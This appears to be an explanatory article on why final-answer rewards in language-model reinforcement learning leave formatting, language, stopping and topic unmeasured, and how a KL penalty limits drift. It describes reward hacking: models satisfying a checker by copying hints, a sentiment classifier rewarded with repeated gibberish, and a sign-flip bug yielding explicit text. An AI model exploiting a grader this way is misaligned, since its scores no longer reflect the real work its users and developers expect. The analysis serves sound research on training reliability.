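# Why reward-only training can erode formatting, stopping and staying on topic, and how a KL penalty guards against it

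## What does a final-answer reward leave unmeasured?

Large language models produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers first train them to predict text from the web, books and code, then to answer questions and follow instructions. Many now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. In mathematics, a program usually scores each attempt by comparing the final answer with a known solution. This score is objective and easy to compute, but it covers very little of what the model writes. The layout of a response, its language and where it ends may add nothing to the score, yet training can change all of them. Many developers have guarded against such changes with a KL penalty, which penalizes divergence from an earlier version of the model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

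### Tokens, responses and policies

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The text a user supplies is called the prompt, and the text the model adds is called the response.

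A response ends when the model produces a stop token, which marks the end of the text, or when it reaches a length limit set by the developer. The model has to predict the stop token as it does any other token, and some models do this better than others. In *Lecture 1* of an online course on training language models, Lambert compares Llama 3.1 405B, before any training in answering questions, with Tülu 3 405B, which had that training. Given the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the Llama model named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, while Tülu 3 gave the name and the dates of the presidency and stopped. Models also differ in which tokens stop them. According to *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026), the base version of Google's Gemma 2 has a single stop token, while the instruction-trained version also stops at a marker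 for the end of a turn in a conversation.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

When a response ends on its own, the last factor in its probability is the probability of the stop token. So a correct solution that ends after the answer and the same solution followed by three stray paragraphs are different responses, each with its own probability.

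Training then repeats a cycle that Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes in three steps: sample several answers to many questions, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and do it again on the same questions. The training is on-policy if the current model wrote the responses. The aim is to raise the expected reward E[r(x, y)], where r(x, y) is the score for response y to question x. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) gives the usual direction of adjustment as the average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x), where ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the model's parameters that most quickly makes response y more likely. The score is a single number that multiplies the adjustment for the entire response.

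### Learned reward models and automatic checks

The score can come from two quite different sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred response higher. The training assumes that a response with score r₁ beats one with score r₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. Because people compare whole responses, clarity, tone, layout and language can all affect the score. But the reward model only approximates their judgement, and a policy can exploit its errors, for example by writing longer responses than anyone wants.

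Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term introduced in *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that verifies the response. The function can run code against a set of tests or compare a mathematical answer with the correct one. *Tulu 3* also covers instructions whose fulfilment a program can check. The final-answer reward, the narrower case that matters most here, depends only on the answer that a program extracts from the response.

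### Four responses with the same score

Lambert's textbook illustrates the method with the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. By convention the model writes its answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around a formula. The grader extracts the contents of the box and returns 1 if they match 77 and 0 if they do not, "regardless of how the model arrived at" the answer. All four of the following invented responses score 1.

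| Response | Text | Extracted answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | The primes below 20 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Their sum is `\boxed{77}`. | 77 | 1 |
| Mixed-language | The first four primes add up to 17. 再加上 11、13、17 和 19,得到 `\boxed{77}`。 | 77 | 1 |
| Garbled | `**2+3+5 ## 7 +11,, 13)) +17 ** +19 = = \boxed{77} $$` | 77 | 1 |
| Run-on | The sum is `\boxed{77}`. Next question: what is the sum of all primes below 10? 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 17, so the answer is 17. | 77 | 1 |

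Most users would want only the tidy one. The other three exaggerate real faults that occur in training. Lambert lists switching languages, repeated text and excessive special characters among the signs that a training run has gone wrong. Wu (2025) found the run-on pattern, called over-generation, in the later stages of reinforcement learning. The model sometimes continued with irrelevant text after its boxed answer, and Wu measured this by counting the tokens after the box.

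A final-answer reward also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is valid. A response that left out 19 and counted 1 and 18 as primes would still arrive at 77 and score 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses one indicator for correct reasoning and another for a correct answer, and the reward in its analysis equals only the answer indicator.

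Write a(y) for the answer that the grader extracts from response y. A final-answer reward then has the form

r(x, y) = R(x, a(y)),

where R is 1 if a(y) equals the reference answer for x and 0 otherwise. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) defines its reward in just this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) splits the same calculation into an extractor and a verifier, and the verifier receives only what the extractor passes on.

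Any two responses with the same extracted answer therefore get the same reward. Responses to the primes question can be grouped by the answer the grader extracts, such as 77 or 76, with one more group for responses that contain no box, which also share a reward. The group for 77 is enormous because it includes texts in any language, of any length and on any subject, as long as the right box is in the right place.

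The expected reward is the probability that the response belongs to the correct class. A policy that always writes the tidy response and one that always writes the run-on response both have an expected reward of 1, so this grader cannot distinguish them, however many responses it scores.

### What a reward pays for, ignores or favours by accident

Developers can also explicitly reward things other than the final answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a scheme from a reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. A response gains 1 point for correct format and loses 1 for incorrect format. It gains 2 more if the answer matches, loses 1.5 if the answer is wrong, and loses 2 if the program cannot find an answer. A correct answer therefore scores 3 points in the right format and still scores 1 in the wrong format.

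Other schemes are stricter. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) multiplies the rest of the score by 1 if the response passes a format check and by 0 if it fails, and also by a second factor between 0 and 1 that depends on language and script. *R3S* (2026), which concerns reasoning in several languages, gives a correct answer 1 if the response is also in the target language, follows the required format and does not degenerate into repetition. A wrong answer that meets those three conditions gets 0.1, and everything else gets 0. The mixed-language response would fail the language condition and get 0, less than a wrong answer that meets all three. Unless the format rule excluded it, the run-on response might well still get 1, because its extra question is in the target language and repeats nothing.

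The reward depends only on what the extraction rule or an added reward term covers. Other features of a response may change without any visible effect on accuracy figures. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) compared an answer-only reward with one that added a format reward, on a task about finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Responses quickly became shorter under the answer-only reward but stayed near their original length with the format reward, although the two models ended with similar accuracy.

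The remaining possibility is easy to overlook: a grader can reward a behaviour that nobody meant to reward, merely through the way it finds the answer. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, collected nine extraction programs from six public code repositories. Some take the last box, some the last number, and some the first number after a row of hash signs or the first text after "Answer:". For the run-on response these rules matter a good deal:

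- If the grader takes the last box, the response keeps its reward only because the second answer, 17, has no box. With a box around 17 it would score 0.
- If the grader takes the last number, it extracts 17 either way, and the response scores 0.
- If the grader takes the first marked answer, nothing after that answer can change the score.

Continuing to write after an answer can therefore lower the reward if the grader scores the last answer, but not if it scores the first. A later section examines whether models learn to stop as a result. Continuing can also raise the reward when the last boxed answer counts, since a response that boxes 76, checks its sum and then boxes the correct answer, 77, scores 1.

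Where a model writes its answer can affect its score as much as the answer itself. Lyu used 500 multiple-choice science questions to compare Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On one question, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put B in a box. Both were right, but a program that looks only for boxes marked only the trained model correct. Scored that way over all 500 questions, training improved accuracy by 30.6 percentage points. When the same texts were scored with an extractor that accepts a stated answer in either form, the gain was 9.8 points, and with one that looks for a line beginning "Answer:", there was a loss of 1.8. These are evaluation scores, but a training reward that uses a box-only extractor would favor boxed answers in the same way.

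How a program handles missing answers can also affect scores. When one of Lyu's programs finds no boxed answer, it returns the whole response. Lyu scored multiple-choice answers by their first character, so a response that began with "Answer" counted as option A. This error came from using the program in a new setting, since its own training code applies it more narrowly.

Length limits can create a reward for finishing. Yang (2026) points out in *What Outcome RL Buys* that a response cut off at the limit scores zero whatever it contains. Yang compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, which the starting models often hit, changes in how often a model finished made up 82% of the change in scores. Under such a rule, the run-on response would lose its point if the invented questions continued up to the limit, but it would keep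 the point if the grader also extracted answers from cut-off text.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

A developer who wants to protect layout, language and stopping with separate reward terms has to anticipate each one and write a check for it. The KL penalty doesn't require these separate checks because it penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, π_ref. This is a frozen copy of the model, usually as it was before reinforcement learning.

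The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, for a prompt x, is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

with the sum over all possible responses y. For each response the logarithm compares its probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. The divergence is the average of that logarithm over responses that the policy writes. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

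Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that the tidy and run-on responses were the only two possible. The reference model writes the tidy one 90% of the time and the run-on one 10% of the time. After some training, the policy writes each half of the time. Then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

Swapping the two models changes the result to 0.368 nats, so the KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. The divergence is large when the policy often writes something that the reference model would hardly ever write. If the reference model had produced the run-on response only once in a thousand times, the same even split would give about 2.76 nats.

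The penalised objective subtracts this quantity from the expected reward:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

averaged over the training prompts. In words, the aim is a high score with little change from the reference model. The number β (beta) sets the exchange rate, as the amount of reward given up per nat of divergence. With β at 0, only the score remains, and Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the same course, notes that many RLVR recipes for reasoning models have no KL term at all.

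In the two-response example, both responses are correct, so the expected reward is 1 before and after training. With β = 0.1, the penalised objective is 1 for the reference model and 1 − 0.1 × 0.511 ≈ 0.949 for the changed policy. With β = 0.01, the gap shrinks to about 0.005. The penalty distinguishes the two policies because it depends on the probabilities of complete responses, including the stop token, while the reward depends only on the extracted answer. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) proves more generally that the policy with the highest penalised objective keeps the reference model's proportions among the correct responses and among the incorrect ones.

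## Why does training change a behaviour the reward ignores?

Training can change the proportions of tidy and run-on responses even though a final-answer reward gives both the same score. It adjusts parameters that many responses share, rather than setting the probability of each response separately, and it uses small samples of text, often with a limit on length. An unrewarded behaviour can change because it uses tokens that could go to reasoning, because it happens to occur in responses that score well, because it depends on the same parameters as correct answers, or by chance.

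### Competition for a limited resource

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied a version of this problem in employee pay in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker has several duties, only some of which the employer can measure well. If the worker cares only about total effort, not how it is divided, higher pay for one duty draws effort away from the others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well. Similarly, factory workers paid per item may make more items but of lower quality.

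Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage that doesn't depend on measured performance, even when the measure is good. They also note that when performance is hard to assess, employers often restrict what workers do instead of paying for each duty. A KL penalty is more like such a restriction than like a bonus.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) applies the same idea to AI systems. In its model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, s₁ to s_L. People value all of them, so the true utility U(s) rises with each. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 stands for limited resources, and C also rises with each attribute, so at the limit one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. The system maximises a proxy in place of U, and the proxy depends on only some of the attributes. Each attribute i has a minimum value, b_i.

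If the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource. Using that resource to increase an attribute in the proxy would raise the proxy, so the optimisation could not have converged.

This needn't be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. For true utility to fall below any chosen level, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require two conditions:

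- The feasible states with at least a given utility must form a closed and bounded set, whichever level of utility one picks. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad.
- At least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough.

Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the first condition. Utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. As an attribute grows, its contribution to utility per unit of resource must shrink towards zero, and each further unit of the attribute must still use at least some fixed positive amount of resource.

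Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, because the system keeps taking resources from diversity and well-being even after the gains in revenue and engagement no longer make up for the losses. Utility also eventually falls when the proxy contains any other pair of the four attributes.

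For a language model, the resource can be the length of the response. Suppose a model has 1,000 tokens and uses t of them for reasoning and the rest to explain its answer to the user. Suppose its accuracy is 1 − exp(−t/400), and an explanation of e tokens is worth 0.3 × (1 − exp(−e/100)) to the user, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. These numbers are invented.

| Reasoning tokens | Explanation tokens | Accuracy (the reward) | Worth of explanation | Total worth to user |
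|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| 800 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |

Moving the first 200 tokens to reasoning helps the user, because the explanation was longer than it needed to be. Total utility peaks at about 785 tokens of reasoning, but the reward keeps rising beyond that point, and a policy that maximises it drops the explanation entirely. This example shows an attribute falling to its minimum, but utility does not become arbitrarily low because an explanation cannot be shorter than zero tokens.

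Competition for tokens matters only if the token limit constrains the response. If the model could write 30,000 tokens and needed only 1,000, including an explanation would not lower the reward. Competition also does little to explain the mixed-language and garbled responses, unless odd text saves tokens, and it cannot explain the run-on response, which uses extra tokens without improving its answer.

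Another limitation is that the model covers only proxies that leave attributes out, whereas a proxy could include every attribute in a simplified form. Neth raised this objection in 2026, according to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026). Cross and colleagues find a condition under which proxies that depend on every attribute can be catastrophic too. The objection hardly affects a final-answer reward, which leaves most attributes out. It matters more for rewards with added terms for format and language, because those terms measure format and language only crudely.

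Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem disappears if the system holds every missing attribute constant, because any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true utility. They add that this is hard to do when the missing attributes are numerous and unknown. A KL penalty is one way to try to hold them constant.

### Credit by association

Even without a length limit, a single score for the whole response says nothing about which part of it earned the score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training reasoning models, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives response i the advantage

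A_i = (R_i − μ) / (σ + ε),

where R_i is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) sets out, GRPO then applies A_i uniformly to every token of the response.

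Suppose a model answers the primes question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If a correct response runs on into a stray second question, every token of that question receives the positive advantage, while a wrong response that stops neatly after its answer has the negative advantage applied to its stop token. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states the general result as a theorem, and notes that a success due to one good step in the middle reinforces "irrelevant preamble and filler" as much as it reinforces that step.

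Uniform credit can even favour the worse of two behaviours. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes long answers from source documents, and the reward is the share of sentences that the sources support. One answer has three supported sentences, one of them just copied, and scores 1. Another has two grounded sentences and one unsupported sentence, and scores 2/3. If these are the only two answers in the group, their advantages are about 1 and −1, so training reinforces the copied sentence and discourages the two grounded sentences in the other answer.

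How much of this survives over many samples? Text that cannot affect the score receives credit that averages out to zero, at least in the plainest form of the method. Suppose that the grader takes the first box. Once the model has closed that box, the score is the same whichever token v comes next, and the average adjustment for the next token is proportional to

Σ π(v | text so far) · ∇ log π(v | text so far) = ∇ Σ π(v | text so far) = ∇ 1 = 0.

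The updates to the possible tokens' probabilities cancel out on average, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Any single batch can still reinforce a stray question, but the next batch is as likely to discourage it.

The cancellation fails if later text can change the score, as it can when the grader scores the last boxed answer. It also fails in the common form of GRPO that divides each response's contribution by its length. Each token in a correct response then gets a larger positive weight if the response stops early, which favours stopping, while each token in a wrong response gets a smaller penalty if the response continues.

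For text before the answer, association with success can be systematic. Suppose that a model starts a fraction s of its responses in Chinese and the rest in English, that one parameter controls this choice, and that accuracy is c_C in Chinese and c_E in English. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to that parameter (the log-odds of choosing Chinese) is

s(1 − s)(c_C − c_E).

With s = 0.1 and accuracies of 0.6 and 0.5, it is 0.009, so training moves towards Chinese even though the score doesn't take language into account. If the accuracies are equal, it is zero. Chinese itself need not cause the higher accuracy, since the model's Chinese solutions might happen to include more checking.

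### Shared parameters and self-reinforcement

In that example, a separate parameter controlled the language. Real networks rarely separate style from substance this cleanly, so a change that makes correct answers more likely can also alter the layout. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition under which wrong answers that a faulty checker accepts grow as a share of all accepted answers. Applying this result to tidy and untidy correct answers is an extension of their work, but the algebra still holds because it requires only two groups of responses that earn 1 and a third that earns 0.

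Let p_T be the probability of a tidy correct response, p_U that of an untidy correct response and p_N that of a response with no reward. The expected reward, J, is p_T + p_U, which is the earlier objective with β = 0. Let q = p_U / J be the untidy share of correct responses. Let g_T, g_U and g_N be the gradients (∇) of log p_T, log p_U and log p_N, each of which is a direction in parameter space.

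The derivation assumes idealised training, in which the parameters move continuously along the exact gradient of J. Call this gradient g.

1. The quantity to follow is the log-odds z = ln(p_U / p_T), which rises exactly when the untidy share rises. Its rate of change is (g_U − g_T) · g, where the dot product measures how well the two directions align.
2. Because J = p_T + p_U, the gradient is g = J[(1 − q)g_T + q g_U]. Because J is also 1 − p_N, it is equally g = −(1 − J)g_N.
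3. Multiplying the first expression by (1 − J), the second by J and adding them gives g = J(1 − J)[(g_T − g_N) + q(g_U − g_T)].
4. Substituting this into step 1 gives

dz/dt = J(1 − J) · [(g_U − g_T) · (g_T − g_N) + q‖g_U − g_T‖²].

The untidy share grows if and only if the sum in square brackets is positive. Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive when the direction that favours tidy correct answers over wrong ones also favours untidy answers over tidy ones. The second term, which they call bias, is never negative. It arises because untidy answers supply a share q of the successes that training reinforces. Negative leakage can cancel or outweigh the bias.

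A toy policy with two parameters, v and w, illustrates the formula. Let v be the log-odds of a correct answer and w + kv the log-odds of an untidy layout, whether or not the answer is correct. Here k measures how strongly a change that improves accuracy also affects layout. The leakage is k − q(1 + k²) and the bias is q(1 + k²), so they add up to k. When k = 0, the untidy share does not change, because the leakage of −q cancels the positive bias of q.

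Now suppose that training raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, so the odds of a correct answer go from 1:1 to 9:1. If k is 0.5, the odds of an untidy layout are multiplied by the square root of 9, which is 3. A model that was untidy 10% of the time (odds of 1:9) becomes untidy 25% of the time (odds of 1:3). If k is −0.5, the untidy share falls to about 4%. The sign of k depends on the network and its earlier training, not on the reward.

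A different simple case has no such built-in link and still produces a shift. Moya and colleagues consider one prompt with a single response in each group, and give each response its own adjustable score, or logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The leakage is then −1 and the bias 2q, and the formula reduces to

dz/dt = (p_U − p_T)(1 − J).

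The more common variant takes a growing share of the correct responses. If untidy correct responses start at 30%, tidy ones at 10% and wrong ones at 60%, the log-odds of untidy to tidy start rising at a rate of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. By the time accuracy reaches 90%, the untidy share of correct answers has gone from 75% to about 89%. With the starting figures reversed, the tidy share grows by the same amount. In this example, self-reinforcement preserves good formatting in a model that already formats most of its correct answers well, and entrenches bad formatting in one that doesn't. The shift slows as accuracy approaches 100%, because there are fewer wrong answers left to displace.

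*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for any number of correct variants. With ordinary gradient steps on the logits, a variant grows if its share of the correct responses exceeds the sum of the squares of all the shares. For shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, that threshold is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, or 38%, so only the first variant grows. With enough training, the variant that was most common at the start takes over.

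This outcome depends on the update method. A natural-gradient update measures the size of a step by the change in the probabilities, not in the parameters. As Rad and colleagues show, it amounts to multiplying each response's probability by exp(ηA), where η is the step size and A the advantage, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. Two responses with the same advantage have their probabilities multiplied by the same number, so the ratio between them never changes. If tidy and untidy correct answers began at 30% and 10%, they would end at 75% and 25% once the wrong answers had gone. The same update follows from penalising KL divergence from the policy at the previous step, which changes as training proceeds, unlike the frozen reference model used in other KL penalties.

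A real network is neither of these simple cases, and Moya and colleagues present the softmax calculation as an illustration, without claiming that every network behaves this way. The general formula describes the direction of change at only one moment, and it assumes exact gradients and a fixed grader. The directions g_T, g_U and g_N change during training, and practical training uses sampled gradients, finite steps and usually an optimiser that rescales the gradients.

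The researchers did, however, test a small language model under realistic conditions. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the checker tested only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt also included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. The researchers first trained Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% copied hints and 40% responses that would fail the check, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the trained model passed the check 99.4% of the time but was fully correct only 2.2% of the time.

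The reward ignored the earlier digits entirely, yet training almost eliminated correct ones. The softmax formula predicts no change when the shares start equal, and chance alone should have raised correctness in some runs, but it fell on average across five runs. Leakage is a plausible reason. Copying the hint works on every prompt, so success on one prompt strengthens copying on all the others, while applying the rules takes more skill. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether ordinary formatting would collapse in the same way, because the researchers designed the prompts to offer a shortcut.

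### Random drift among equal variants

An unrewarded feature can change even without competition, association with success or leakage, because training estimates its gradient from a limited number of responses, and the mix of styles among them varies by chance.

Suppose that 25% of a model's correct responses are untidy, and that a batch contains eight correct responses and some wrong ones. On average, two of the eight will be untidy, but about 10% of such batches will have no untidy correct responses and about 11% will have four or more. The update reinforces whatever mix came up. The next batch is sampled from the slightly changed policy, and nothing in the reward pulls the share back to 25%. These small sampling errors can accumulate over thousands of steps.

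Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, where chance alone can make one of two equally fit variants more common. In their analysis, the typical size of the fluctuation is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses per prompt, so quadrupling the responses halves it. Fluctuations also shrink as a variant's probability approaches 0 or 1. A layout that has almost vanished is rarely sampled, so training has little opportunity to bring it back. If every response in a group is correct, every advantage is zero and the group causes no drift.

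Drift can combine with self-reinforcement. In the softmax case, an equal split between tidy and untidy responses is unstable, because once chance makes one slightly more common, the gradient increases its lead. Repeating the training with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run, can distinguish the causes. Leakage or competition should push a feature in the same direction in every run, while drift should push it in different directions across runs.

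### What answer-only training permits

How far could such changes go without lowering the score? Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that there is no limit for a final-answer reward, and that there is one for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written examples. They define language drift as

LD(π) = E[KL(P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))],

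where P_human is the distribution of text that people would write, including both the reasoning and the answer, and E averages over prompts. The order of the two distributions is the reverse of that in the KL penalty, and the comparison is with human language, not with a reference model. This divergence becomes large when the policy hardly ever writes something that people often write.

Suppose that, for one prompt, people write a tidy correct solution 99% of the time and a garbled correct one 1% of the time. A policy that reverses these percentages has a drift of about 4.5 nats. If it writes the tidy solution only once in a million attempts, the drift is about 13.6 nats, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The expected reward is 1 in all of these cases because both solutions are correct.

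Sullivan and Koller's first theorem generalises this. They treat any sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls as a training run. For each prompt, they take the reasoning that people would be least likely to write and follow it with the answer most likely to be correct. They then mix the starting policy with one that always produces this text, steadily increasing the second policy's share. The expected reward cannot fall below its starting value, because the added policy answers as well as any policy can. But the probability of all other text shrinks towards zero, so the drift grows without bound.

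Sullivan and Koller's second theorem concerns supervised fine-tuning, which they represent as a sequence of policies whose cross-entropy with the training examples never rises. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln π(y | x) over the examples, so it becomes very large if the policy gives a common example almost no probability. If 90% of the examples are tidy and 10% are garbled, and the model starts at 50% of each, it can never fall below 50% tidy, because that would raise the cross-entropy. With the human habits above, its drift can never exceed about 0.64 nats. Sullivan and Koller prove that a finite bound on the drift always exists, provided that the example distribution, the human distribution and the starting model all give every possible text at least a little probability.

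A policy can have infinite drift in this sense and still write sensible text. For example, a policy that always gave the right answer in flawless English would have infinite drift, because people sometimes make mistakes and the policy never would. The bound for supervised training may also be very large, and Sullivan and Koller point out that a supervised run could drift more than a reinforcement learning run on the same task.

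More importantly, the first theorem shows only that a final-answer reward permits unlimited drift. The sequence of policies in the proof meets the definition of a training run, but the proof gives no reason to think that gradient updates would produce it. Sullivan and Koller say that this kind of training does not in itself cause drift, and they cite evidence that on-policy training tends to find solutions close to its starting point. They hypothesise that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour, and so arises mainly on tasks that the original model could not already do. In their experiments on three small models, two had to learn most of the task, and their reasoning became harder to follow than after supervised training. This did not happen with the third model, which mainly had to learn to stop after its answer.

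## What happens to coherence, topic, language and format?

Experiments confirm that training can change behaviour the reward ignores, with effects ranging from almost no change to complete gibberish. The worst damage appears in the oldest studies, which used small models and rewards that nonsense could satisfy. Recent reasoning models usually give coherent answers. The clearest changes are in which language they reason in and how easy their reasoning is to follow.

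### Early evidence from communication games

Before chatbots were common, researchers studied the problem with pairs of cooperating neural networks. One network writes a message, the other acts on it, and the reward depends only on whether the task succeeds. A network that starts out writing English can therefore gradually stop using it.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) built such a game from translation. One model translated French image captions into English, and another translated that English into German. Both had already learned translation from a collection of talks. The French–English model's reward was then the log-probability that the English–German model gave to the correct German caption, so the reward did not score the English directly.

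The researchers measured both languages with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. Training raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Most of the improvement in German did not depend on this drift in English, because the German score still reached 22.37 when Lee and colleagues froze the French–English model and trained only the other one. Letting the English drift added about 2 points to the German score and took nearly 15 off the English score.

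Adding a reward for fluent English, scored by a separate language model, brought the English score back to between 21.6 and 25.1, depending on what text that model was trained on. The German score also rose, to about 27, so in this game protecting the English helped with the task.

But fluency alone does not keep a message on topic. Lee and colleagues give the example of a message meant to be about two elephants and a lion. The sentence "democracy is a political system" would satisfy a fluency reward because it is good English, even though it is about something else. When they added a reward for matching the image that the caption described, the English score rose by a further 1 to 2 points. A KL penalty can also partly keep output on topic, because the reference model is conditioned on the prompt. It would give the sentence about democracy a very low probability as a translation of a caption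 about elephants.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tested a KL penalty directly in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. A speaker model that had learned to caption cartoon scenes described one of two scenes, and a listener model that learned alongside the speaker had to pick the right one. The researchers also tested the messages on people.

| Speaker's training | Log-probability of message as English | Three-word overlap with human captions | Success with model listener | Success with human listener |
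|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | −8.63 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Captions, then reward without KL penalty | −442 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Captions, then reward with KL penalty | −11.75 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Without the KL penalty, one of the speaker's messages began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. With the penalty, the speaker wrote "mike is sitting on the tent" about the same scene, which is grammatical but wrong about where Mike was sitting. The penalty preserved most of the grammar, but people still understood the speaker less often than before the reward training.

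Part of the reason is that the two models had developed private meanings. In one test the speaker wrote "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. The model listener still chose the correct scene, but a person could only guess. Lazaridou and colleagues found the same effect when the speaker could choose only among captions that people had written. When training could also adjust how both models processed images, the model listener chose correctly 96% of the time and people 88%. This kind of drift requires a listener that also learns. RLVR checks answers with a fixed program, which cannot develop a private code with the policy, so this result matters less for RLVR than the collapse in grammar does.

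### Coherence and topic under a learned reward

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) contains an early, explicit statement of why a KL penalty matters for behaviour that the reward leaves out. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from novels in a positive or vividly descriptive style. People compared four continuations at a time and picked the happiest or most descriptive. Apart from a separate rule about where sentences ended, the researchers asked only about style, and wrote that they "rely on the KL term to encourage coherence and topicality".

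To see what happened without the penalty, the researchers replaced the human judges with a classifier trained to recognise positive product reviews. The reward was the classifier's log-odds that the text was positive. The printed samples began with three unrelated passages, about a lover's generosity, somebody's clothes and an aircraft that had exploded. The model continued all three with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The string was incoherent and did not depend on the passage, yet its mean score was about +8.0, meaning that the classifier rated it about 99.97% likely to be positive.

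One might suspect that the model had simply become too repetitive. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over many different texts. The output became more varied ("Love this ride instantly" was a recurring phrase) but it was still gibberish, with about the same score. The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus and one further term:

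−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · (entropy of π) + β · E[ln π_ref(y | x)],

where E averages over responses that the policy writes. The last term is higher for text that the reference model considers likely after that prompt. The failed runs had the entropy but lacked this term, so the term appears to be what keeps the text in English and on the subject.

With the penalty, the researchers adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 nats for descriptive ones. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88% of comparisons for the positive task and 86% for the descriptive one. The samples were readable and followed the story. After a passage set in a police station, one began "The constable stood up and smiled as he saw them".

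This is good evidence that a KL penalty can preserve coherence, but weaker evidence of how badly outputs degrade under a final-answer reward. The sentiment classifier read the entire continuation and scored gibberish higher than ordinary prose, so training pushed the model towards gibberish. A program that reads only a boxed answer would give gibberish and ordinary prose the same score if the answer were the same.

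A coding error during the project reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced nonsense, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest human ratings while keeping it close to natural language. Raters had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The penalty preserved coherence here but did not keep the model on topic, presumably because the reward for changing topic outweighed the penalty for diverging.

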